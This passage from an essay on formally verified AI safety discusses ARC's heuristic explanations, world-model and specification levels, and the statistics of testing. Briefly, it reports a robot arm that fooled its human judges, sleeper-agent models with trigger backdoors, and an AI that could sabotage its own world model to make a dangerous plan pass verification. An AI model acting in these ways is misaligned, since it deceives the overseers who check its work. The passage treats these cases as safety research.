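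Proving that errors are unrelated is often harder than proving that they follow a pattern. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although no one has found a reason to doubt it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024, therefore calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It proposes assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a relation.

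A heuristic explanation formally describes the structure in a network that matters for some behaviour. An algorithm uses this description to calculate a best guess about the behaviour, treating everything the description leaves out as random. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, an explanation modelled on the cubic proof gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

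However, a best guess can be wrong, and newly discovered structure can change it, so it is not the sound bound that Dalrymple and colleagues require at level 9 of their scale.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that an explanation could be a statistical model of the numbers that the network computes internally, for instance a bell curve fitted to each layer in turn. Bell curves are too simple to explain everything a trained network does, so a realistic explanation would be far more complicated. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It contrasts the "partial, human understanding" that most interpretability research aims for with its own goal of "full, algorithmic understanding".

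### Scoring an explanation without reading it

If people can't judge an explanation, an algorithm needs some other way to tell a good one from a bad one. ARC's method, surprise accounting, measures how much luck is still needed to account for the behaviour. The unit is the bit. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly guessing one toss of a fair coin carries one bit. The score adds two parts:

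total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. If each output were a coin toss, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise.

Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR. This costs one bit, because the gate could just as well have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits. Closer inspection turns up further patterns:

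| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. "A or not A" is always true, so no surprise remains. A list of all 256 outputs would also leave no surprise, but the list would take 256 bits to write down. The score therefore penalises explanations that merely record the behaviour.

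Here the best explanation is a proof that anyone can follow. An explanation doesn't have to be readable to be scored, because a program can add up the bits for a million patterns as easily as for three. But the number of bits depends on which circuits are considered typical. The OR gate takes one bit only if we assume beforehand that AND and OR are equally likely, and that assumption is somewhat arbitrary.

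### Unusual reasons and rare failures

ARC originally hoped to use explanations to catch behaviour that looks good for the wrong reason. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives the example of a robot arm that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball. The arm learned to hold its hand in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the people who judged the camera image could not tell the difference.

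In mechanistic anomaly detection, which Mark Xu of ARC discussed with Filan (2023), an algorithm would first find an explanation of why the images look good during normal operation. For the arm, the explanation would be that the fingers close around the ball. The algorithm would then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new image that looks good, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. Nobody would have to understand the explanation or recognise the trick.

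ARC has not worked out how to do this. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it had mostly been set aside. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper on a related approach, reports an early sign that something similar might work. It found unusually strong interactions between internal features in "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave when they see a trigger.

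ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a network fails. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

ARC calculates that about three million samples would be enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. Developers could then train the network to reduce its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if it had never failed in a test.

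A companion program would build an explanation for ARC's estimating algorithm while the network trains. Unlike a proof checker or the verifier of Wu and colleagues, the algorithm would not have to verify the explanation, so the companion program would also have to be trusted. ARC wants the estimates to be accurate on average over the random choices made in training.

Winer's reason for following the training so closely is that inspecting the weights afterwards might be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals how it works, and a network's weights might be scrambled in the same way.

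### Results up to 2026

ARC's standard for success is the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that, for every type of network, some algorithm, given a suitable explanation of the network, can estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as random testing using the same amount of compute. The algorithm is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

The main published result, in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026), is a way to estimate the average output of simple, untrained networks with random weights. ARC does this from the weights alone, without running the networks. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they often took longer on real hardware. They also estimated some probabilities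 100 times smaller than random testing could measure, with an error below 30%.

These results test the estimating algorithm but not the explanations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* points out that problems without learned parameters need no explanation. Training creates the structure that an explanation would have to describe, and the published method does not yet work on trained networks. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has opened a public contest to improve its algorithms, again for random networks.

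Earlier tests on trained transformers with one to four layers were less encouraging. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that use a network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain random testing, but worse than more sophisticated tests that treat the network as a black box.

### Who has to understand the structure

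The compact-proof experiments support the claim that short, useful proofs require understanding, at least for toy networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise holds that a useful bound generally requires an explanation of the network's causal mechanism. But in the experiments, "understanding" means having few unexplained dimensions, which a program can count. People found the structure and designed the proof strategies, so the experiments can't show whether a machine could have done this without them.

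Human-readable explanations have weaknesses of their own. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a substitute for part of the network that expresses its activity as a short list of labelled features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the labels can change even when a sentence's meaning stays the same. In one example, a paraphrase changed the main features from the culture of a pathogen to workplace culture, which might lead a safety auditor to approve a dangerous request. When one word was swapped for a synonym, the strongest features before and after overlapped by only 27% in GPT-2's least stable layer. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of such swaps.

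Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to calculate a limit on how far a stand-in can deviate from the part of the network it represents. Retraining one stand-in to account for this limit reduced the limit by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would survive a paraphrase. People may therefore need a machine to check whether an explanation they can read is accurate.

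Automated compact proofs are at a similarly early stage. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how a program could turn a learned set of features into a proof, so nobody has to write one by hand for each network. In tests on a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single type of layer but worthless for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff's verifiers also handle only one layer at a time.

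Neither approach has produced a useful guarantee for a complete large language model. In the 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations of such models exist. The plan also requires that finding an explanation be not much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

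## Whether the world model has to be understandable

Even with a perfect explanation of a neural network, people would know only what the network computes. Whether its outputs hurt anybody depends on what happens next, and a formal safety argument uses the world model to predict that.

A short program can check a proof that nobody has read, because the proof and the rules of logic are written down. No program can check a world model this way, because there is no full written description of the world to compare it with. A program can only compare the model's predictions with measurements that somebody has already taken. People who can't understand the model therefore need some other reason to trust it.

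### Six levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it. Levels 2 and 3 use causal models, which describe how events cause other events, so a user can calculate the effects of an action.

| Level | World model | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and design of the AI system contain hidden assumptions about the world | Tests of the AI system |
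| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Tests of its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | It gives enough weight to models that people have already made, such as those in the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning | Human experts have audited them fully |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The proof and the evidence for those laws |
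| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof |

Only level 3 depends on people auditing the model itself. Level 2 replaces the audit with a comparison to known models. Level 4 replaces it with a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physics, meaning that it never rules out anything the laws of physics allow. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physical laws and have to be measured.

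Level 5 suits rules that don't depend on the surroundings, such as a limit on the speeds the hospital robot's software may command. No proof at this level can cover the rule "hurt nobody", because in some possible worlds any movement hurts somebody.

Developers can mix levels within one system, for instance by using level 5 for sensors and a lower level for social behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. This seems too high for one of their examples, an epidemic simulator, because nobody derives the spread of a disease from the laws of physics. Levels 1 to 3 look realistic for models of people, economies and ecosystems, and for those models it matters a great deal whether tests can replace an audit.

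### Why people might have to read the model

The *Safeguarded AI* programme makes the strictest demand for readability. According to its thesis, the world model "must be audited by teams of humans" because the verifier treats it as the truth about what might occur. The model's language therefore has to be understandable to people as well as suitable for formal proof. The programme planned tools that would let experts on power grids or epidemics build such models without being mathematicians.

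Dalrymple and colleagues set a weaker requirement. They write that a trusted model should "ideally" be interpretable, and elsewhere that its relevant parts should be "auditable or monitorable at run time", which would allow monitoring instead of an audit.

An example from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a research agenda by Florent Delgrange, illustrates what a human reader might contribute. A delivery robot in a warehouse learns a world model while driving mostly along the main corridor. It then finds a shortcut it has rarely used, which the model predicts is safe because no forklift passed while the robot was collecting data. The robot could collide with a forklift there despite a valid safety proof based on this model. A warehouse worker who understood the model would notice at once that it had no forklifts on the shortcut.

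Having people read the world model also offers some protection against sabotage by the AI that wrote it. The argument for leaving proofs unread was that a checker's verdict doesn't depend on the aims of the AI that wrote the proof, but world models have no such checker. An AI that writes both a plan and the model used to judge it could make a dangerous plan look safe by leaving one consequence out of the model, and every line of the proof would still be correct. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* opposes fully automating world modelling for this reason. It proposes that narrow AI systems assist human experts, for example by generating cases in which the current model implies something surprising.

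A world model might be much easier to read than the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. A person can learn the rules in an afternoon, but a strong chess program may be too complex for anyone to understand. They add that only experience will show whether the same is true in other domains.

Understanding a model helps people check its structure more than its numbers. In the hospital example, the model gives the detector a 0.0005 probability of missing a person. A nurse who reads this can ask whether the figure covers patients in wheelchairs, but she can't tell from reading it whether the true probability is 0.0005 or 0.005. People can also misjudge what a set of rules implies even when they understand each rule.

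### Accurate or readable

People make the corridor much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, since a model that accurate would amount to an artificial general intelligence. An economy is no easier to model, because it consists of people who respond to one another. The modeller may have to choose between leaving out details to keep the model readable and adding them to make it predict well.

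Nobody has shown that this trade-off is unavoidable, and simple models sometimes predict well. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Three springs are easy to understand, but it took data to find out that they were enough, and Ammann notes that nobody has certified how large the approximation's error can be.

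For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving up prediction. The model lists a set of behaviours that a person might show, without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier must establish that the system is safe for every behaviour on the list. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic. If B is the set of permitted behaviours and π the AI system's policy, the verifier has to bound

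max over b in B of P(harm | π, b),

which is the risk under the worst behaviour in the set. A model that predicted behaviour would instead give the average risk, weighted by how often each behaviour occurs.

Suppose the hospital robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. The model allows people to walk in any direction and to turn or stop at any time, but never to move faster than 2 metres per second. While the robot brakes, a person can cover at most 1 metre and the robot at most 0.5 metres. If it brakes whenever somebody comes within 1.5 metres, it will have stopped before anyone can reach it. The proof takes two lines and doesn't need a model of how people decide where to walk, although it assumes that the detector sees everyone.

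However, in a corridor 2 metres wide the robot can never keep 1.5 metres away from a person walking past. It has to stop each time it meets someone, about 40 times a day, even though nearly all of these people would have walked by without trouble. If it slows to 0.2 metres per second, with the same brakes, it can stop in a tenth of a second and needs a gap of only 22 centimetres to keep moving. But it then takes two and a half minutes to travel down a 30-metre corridor instead of 30 seconds.

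The assumption about speed is also easy to read, and anybody who works in a hospital will know it is false, because staff run to emergencies. At 5 metres per second, a runner covers 2.5 metres while the robot brakes from full speed, so the robot would have to start braking when the runner is 3 metres away. Even a large set of trials might not reveal the problem, because it might not include an emergency.

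When a system affects many people, averages can make some of this caution unnecessary. Suppose each of a million households has a 0.05 probability of switching on a kettle in a given minute. If they decide independently, the expected number is 50,000 with a standard deviation of about 218, so a grid operator can rely on a figure between 49,000 and 51,000 without predicting what any single household will do. That range is wrong at half-time in a football final, because the match leads many households to switch on their kettles at the same time. Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains, but a poor one for problems that depend on individuals whose actions don't average out.

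She also doubts that it can produce safe chatbots. A person might do almost anything after reading a sentence. If the permitted set contains all of those reactions, no sentence can be proved safe, not even a weather report. A useful guarantee would require the modeller to exclude some reactions, which takes an accurate theory of how people respond to language.

### How far testing goes

If a model can't be both accurate and readable, developers could choose accuracy and rely on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much an imperfect model weakens a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof establishes that the policy meets the specification for n steps if the model is right. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

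(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 0.99. It is only a lower bound, because an error in the model may not cause an accident, but it falls quickly as steps add up. If each crossing counts as a step, the hospital robot takes 73,000 steps a year, so the bound for a year is 48%. For a single day of 200 crossings, the chance of a model error is up to 0.2%, twice the collision risk that the proof allows.

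Somebody has to establish the value of ε. If the model is wrong with probability ε in each trial, then N independent trials will all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For 95% confidence that ε is no higher than 0.00001, this probability must be at most 5% when ε has exactly that value:

(1 − 0.00001)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,572.

The developer needs roughly 300,000 trials without a single failure. One robot would take about four years to make that many crossings, but a hundred robots would take 15 days. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 474,000. Companies can run this many trials on a machine that is cheap to copy and test, without anyone having to understand the model.

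But the crossings also have to be independent. If the same crowd, lighting and floor affect 100 crossings in a row, so that the model is right or wrong for all of them, 300,000 crossings count as only 3,000 independent trials. These support an ε of 0.001, which lowers the bound for 1,000 steps from 99% to 37%.

The calculation also assumes that the robot will meet the same conditions in use as in the trials. Suppose one crossing in a thousand involves something that never came up in the trials, such as an evacuation, and the model is wrong in a tenth of those cases. The overall error rate is then about 0.00011, and the bound for 1,000 steps is 90% instead of 99%. More trials under the old conditions would not reveal the difference, however many were run.

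Dalrymple and colleagues criticise road tests on the same grounds. An autonomous car that has driven a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, provided that it keeps driving in the same conditions. But human drivers may change those conditions by becoming more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create new situations itself, so they advise developers to assume that conditions will change.

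Finally, many errors don't show up in a single trial. If a person moves at 3 metres per second, the model that allows only 2 is plainly wrong. If the detector misses somebody, the model that gives misses a small probability may still be right. The formula can cover this case if ε stands for the largest difference, in any situation the robot can reach, between the probability that the model gives to some event in the next step and the true one. But such a difference is harder to measure. In the hospital model, a person is present and the detector misses them in one crossing out of 10,000. Estimating that rate to within 0.00001, with 95% confidence, takes

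1.96² × 0.0001 / 0.00001² ≈ 3.8 million crossings,

or more than 50 years for one robot.

### Other substitutes for reading

Researchers can also measure how much a model loses by simplifying. A learned world model usually treats many situations as one. Its abstraction error is large if situations it treats as the same lead to different outcomes or rewards. If the error is small enough everywhere, a proof about the simple model also gives a weaker guarantee about the detailed environment. A program can estimate the error even if nobody knows what the model's internal states mean.

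Delgrange describes current estimates as conservative and often static, meaning they assume a fixed set of data or a fully explored environment. Those assumptions fail once the robot changes its behaviour and visits new places. He proposes updating the estimates while the robot works and having the verifier mark places with too little data as uncertified. The warehouse robot would then avoid the shortcut, even though neither it nor the verifier would have any information about forklifts. This protects against missing data, but not against changes in the warehouse. If forklifts start using the main corridor next month, the robot will have plenty of old data from there, but that data will be misleading.

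A related method keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it can be certified as an improvement under all of them. According to Delgrange, the method needs a lot of data and has not been scaled to general environments.

The level 2 test, which checks whether a generator agrees with known science, takes little effort and catches some serious mistakes. For example, it would catch a generator of epidemic models that gives almost no weight to the standard models of how infections spread. But a generator that passes may still give a third of its weight to theories that nobody has examined. The test is also least informative in fields that have no established science to compare a model with, which is where people would most like to use a learned model.

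Run-time monitoring needs a model that can predict only a short way ahead. Ammann describes a design called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. At each step, the system predicts whether the cautious controller could still bring it to safety after two more steps. If not, the cautious controller takes over immediately. Because the predictions cover such a short period, small errors have little time to grow. But the system uses the model at every step, so the chance that the model is wrong at least once increases the longer the system runs.

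Monitoring works best for errors that are visible early. A robot that brakes at 3 metres for anyone moving faster than 2 metres per second can respond to the running nurse in time. But if a robot's detector misses twice as many people as the model assumes, it may take months of data for anyone to notice. The backup needs assumptions too, ideally weaker ones. A self-driving car can't just switch off on a motorway, so its backup must steer it to a safe stop. Dalrymple and colleagues would give the backup its own world model. No backup controller can undo a first error such as the release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory.

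### Programs and theories

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice between accuracy and readability by having AI write world models as programs. In a probabilistic program, some lines make random choices. A program of this kind for the hospital corridor would randomly choose whether a person is present, whether the detector misses them and whether they step aside, then report whether there was a collision. A logic program would consist of facts and rules, such as "if a person is present and the robot is moving, a collision is possible". A competent reader can question both kinds of program line by line.

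Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be interpretable by default if the language models that write them were trained on human-written code. They expect predictive accuracy to be harder to achieve. They also suggest translating between programs and ordinary language. If an AI describes a program in English, and a program rebuilt from that description behaves the same way, the description probably includes everything important. The check is weaker when the same AI does both translations, since it may interpret a phrase differently from a human reader. An accurate description of a million lines of code may also be too long for anyone to read in full.

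Delgrange suggests a cycle in which a language model writes a world model in PRISM, a language for systems with random behaviour, and a probabilistic model checker calculates what the program implies. The language model revises the program when the checker finds an inconsistency or a counterexample. The robot then acts on the result, collects new observations and starts again. If it finds a corridor blocked, for instance, it would rewrite both the task and the program. Delgrange would also reward the language model during training for programs that pass the checker. However, the checker establishes only that a program is consistent and meets the specification. A program that passes would earn the same reward even if it described a corridor that doesn't exist, so the model's accuracy depends entirely on the new observations.

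Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would rather not depend on a single model. His "cautious scientist" AI would consider many theories about the world and weight each theory T by its probability given the data D. By Bayes' rule,

P(T | D) is proportional to P(D | T) × P(T),

so a theory gains weight if it was plausible beforehand and if the data are what it would lead one to expect. Nobody can calculate these weights exactly for a realistic set of theories. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a neural network can learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their weights, and the approximation should improve with more training.

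Suppose the hospital has a new floor polish. A theory with 98% of the weight holds that polish makes no difference, and under that theory the chance of a collision on a certain route is 0.0001. The remaining 2% belongs to a theory on which the wheels slip, with a collision chance of 0.1. The weighted average is

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0021.

A rule that permits anything under 0.005 would let the robot move. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues worked on a more cautious rule, based on the theories that predict the most harm while still being plausible. If a theory with 2% of the weight counts as plausible, the robot stays where it is. This is the same caution as in the nondeterministic models of people, and it has the same drawback. Since 2025 Bengio has pursued the approach under the name Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The intended system would explain and predict without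 goals of its own, and it could estimate the risk of another AI's actions before that AI takes them.

In such a design, people would need to understand only the theories that the network produces, not the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that can be converted into ordinary language and back with little error. But an auditor can read only a few of them. If a dangerous theory has 1% of the weight, an auditor who reads 20 samples has an 18% chance of seeing it. A program that searches directly for harmful theories could show the auditor which ones to read. Neither the auditor nor the program can find a theory that the network cannot express.

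### Whether good enough models are possible

Some critics think the discussion is premature, because nobody will have a good enough world model to read or test. According to Ammann, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs will at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, where engineers could guarantee that the rover's software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete data on the starting conditions.

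Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without anybody knowing the temperature, so it doesn't need complete data on the starting conditions. She applies this to viruses. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would require an impossible amount of detail about the body. To establish that a virus can't infect people, she would check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any lets the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and, say, 3,000 on the cells, that is 30,000 small simulations instead of one enormous one. She accepts that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

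The virus example assumes that every harmful route goes through such a pair of proteins. That assumption is short and explicit enough for a biologist to dispute. Omohundro prefers to drop the model and have DNA synthesis machines make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, which relies on human judgement instead.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted and turned down co-authorship, was not convinced by Ammann's reply. He finds it absurd to claim that anyone can produce models that are both sound and informative for the systems that matter. He complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to show that their method is feasible, but near-future general AI to show that it is necessary. He likes run-time monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who had a guarantee. Ammann has the better argument on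 this last point, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring checks for signs that the model is wrong.

Another critic, with a background in program synthesis, asked how anyone could model human psychology soundly enough to show that an AI won't exploit it. Ammann's proposal avoids this problem for some tasks. If a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can either give that solution or decline to answer. That choice conveys at most one bit of information, so the AI has little room to manipulate anyone, and nobody needs to model the reader's mind. But few tasks outside mathematics and engineering have a single correct answer, and the critic asked what share of economically valuable work the method would cover.

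Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the AI systems people fear most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require predicting the world well. So if AI becomes that dangerous, good enough models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that models can be accurate, but it doesn't show that people could read them, because the knowledge that makes the plans work might exist only in the weights of the AI that people are trying to control.

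The *Safeguarded AI* programme chose a more limited test: a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. Grid engineers already have models they understand, and differences among millions of customers average out. A success there would provide the working example Hatfield-Dodds requested, but it would not show what to do about a system that talks to people one at a time.

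## Whether a machine can check a specification against what people want

Someone with a perfect world model of the hospital could predict everything the delivery robot might cause, but would still have to decide which outcomes are acceptable. The specification records that decision. For this robot, it limits the chance of a collision to 1% a day. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit all night meets the specification because it doesn't collide with anyone, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does, even though anyone who works in the hospital would object to the blocked exit.

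No proof checker could have raised that objection, for a reason that applies to every specification:

1. A checker establishes relations between formal objects, for example that a proof follows from certain axioms.
2. What people want from a system is not a formal object.
3. Showing that a specification captures what people want means comparing the two.
4. Therefore no checker can show this on its own.

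One objection to premise 1 is that an AI system can read an ordinary request and judge whether a specification matches it. But that judgement is an opinion, which people can't verify the way they verify a certificate.

Premise 2 is more open to dispute. People are physical systems, so a complete formal description of the hospital's staff might include whatever they want. Someone would still have to confirm that the description was accurate and decide which facts about a brain count as wanting something. Some wants also don't exist yet. For example, the staff may form a view on whether the robot can wait in the chapel doorway only after they find it there.

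The conclusion still allows machines to do almost all of the work. Advocates of machine checking have three ways to reduce what is left for people.

### Checking against a more abstract specification

Engineers can write a more general requirement and have a checker prove that the detailed specification implies it. For the robot, the general requirement might be at most a 1% chance per day of injuring someone. To derive this from the collision limit, the proof needs the premise that the robot can injure people only by colliding with them. If the world model includes evacuations, that premise is false and the proof fails. Engineers who investigate the failure will then discover the problem with the fire exit, even if none of them had thought of it before.

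However, somebody has to accept the injury limit, which would still permit a robot that films patients. An even more general requirement could cover privacy, but somebody would have to accept that one too. The checking therefore ends with a person who reads a statement and agrees to it.

A specification can be much shorter than the program or proof it applies to. "The output is in increasing order and contains the same items as the input" is a complete specification for a sorting program of any length. *LeanMarathon* (2026) mentions a machine-checked proof of roughly 4,000 lines for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. His problems often take only a few lines to state in Lean.

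Sometimes people don't have to write the general requirement. For an AI that translates a program from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring that the new program be equivalent to the old one. Users have already accepted the old program, although the translation will preserve any bugs they haven't noticed. A requirement can also be easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can formally define what it means for a car to hit a pedestrian, but nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian by the car's camera software.

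General requirements tend to use words that are harder to define. "Injury" covers more than "collision", so more depends on how the engineers define it. A reader who accepts the short statement without reading the definitions has checked very little.

### Learning the specification from people

Another approach, reward learning, tries to formalize what people want. A program uses people's choices to infer a function that gives higher scores to the outcomes they prefer. A verifier could then prove that an AI system respects this function. Dalrymple and colleagues see serious difficulties. Most kinds of data fit several different functions, even with infinite data. The learned function often depends heavily on assumptions about how people choose, and people typically can't interpret it.

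A small example illustrates the first two problems. Suppose hospital porters choose corridor A over corridor B 73% of the time. A common model of imperfect choice is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much worse B is and β is how consistently the porters follow their preferences. A figure of 73% means that βd is about 1. So d could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. Watching the porters for longer gives a more precise value for βd but never separates the two factors. If the specification forbids any route more than 5 units worse than the best one, corridor B is allowed under the first assumption and forbidden under the second. Somebody has to judge how consistent the porters are.

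In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, developers treat the interaction between a human and an AI as a game in which both share a reward function that only the human knows, so the AI has to keep learning from the human's feedback instead of following a function fixed in advance. But any guarantee may still depend on assumptions about how the human's behaviour reveals their preferences.

Learning makes the human task easier in one respect, since porters can choose between two corridors without reading a formula. But their choices provide no information about fire exits if no choice involved one.

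### Comparing the specification with tests

A third approach compares the specification with examples of what people want. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, accepts that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with both copies of the 2 removed. Each reading has a precise formal specification, but the wording of the request doesn't show which one the user meant.

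Lahiri measures a specification against a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output the user wants. He calls the specification sound if it accepts every pair. A program measures completeness by altering the outputs and calculating the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Engineers can run both checks before anyone has written the software.

In one case, GPT-4 had written a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It had two conditions:

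- If a number is in the result, it is in both lists.
- No number appears in the result twice.

This specification would pass a program that always returns an empty list, because the empty list satisfies both conditions for any input. Expert reviewers still rated it "strong". The first condition is only an implication, when it should have required that a number is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

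For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the user wants 2, 3. Both versions of the specification accept this answer, so both are sound on this test. Five altered outputs show how they differ:

| Altered output | With the implication | With the equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 2 | Accepts | Accepts |

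Completeness on these five is 40% for the original and 80% for the corrected version. The last row reveals a fault only if the user cares about the order. A program can report that the specification accepts 3, 2, but only the user knows whether it should.

In the same evaluation, automated measures found five faulty specifications that reviewers had missed. People had mislabelled three of them, and copying errors had made the other two inconsistent. This is good evidence that machines should help check specifications and that an expert's approval is not enough.

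The scores are only as reliable as the tests and the alterations. If the tests omit the empty list, the faulty specification looks better than it is. Still, the user only has to answer questions such as "Is 2, 3 the right result here?", and a tool can focus these questions on inputs where candidate programs disagree, as Lahiri's TiCoder does. A test for the fire exit is harder to write because someone must first consider that there could be a fire.

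### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if developers managed to produce it. People have something to judge at every level.

| Level | Specification | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The system's behaviour, if they look at it |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges | Each system |
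| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Whether the AI reads the text as they would |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Whether the rules are right and sufficient |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for some human concepts | The logic, and examples of the networks' answers |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Every part, and whether any are missing |
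| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A much larger set of rules |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want, in all contexts | Whether it really is complete |

At level 4, the hospital's rule might be "whenever the robot obstructs an exit, it moves away within ten seconds". A nurse can follow the logic of this rule. The word "obstructs", however, stands for a neural network that has learned the concept from examples. The network is "uninterpreted", which means that the proof uses its answers without any account of how it reaches them. The chance of an obstruction then has two parts:

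P(obstruction) ≤ P(network reports an obstruction) + P(obstruction that the network misses).

A verifier can limit the first part. The second depends on how often the network disagrees with people, so estimating it requires scenes that people have labelled. At this level, people can examine how the concepts combine but not how the network represents them.

A level 5 specification contains no such hidden parts. AI might write 40 short rules for the robot, and people would read them all. Any two rules may conflict, and 40 rules form 780 pairs. For example, "stop when the fire alarm sounds" and "never stand in front of an exit" both look sensible, but the robot can't obey both if the alarm sounds as it passes an exit. A checker can find this conflict without help, but people must decide which rule takes priority. Dalrymple and colleagues mention "rulebooks" for self-driving cars that record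 such priorities. People who read all 40 rules may still not notice that a rule about exits is missing.

A level 7 specification would leave nothing out, but it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a specification had reached that level.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most approaches to AI safety share these difficulties, because they also need a formal statement of what the system should do or optimise. They also point to easier tasks, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a computer without the correct credentials. People can agree on that requirement without first agreeing on what counts as harm.

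### When AI proves the wrong theorem

Mathematicians have unusually good conditions for writing specifications because their statements are short, their vocabulary is largely standard, and experts can compare the formal version with the original. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Every contribution needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Even so, contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

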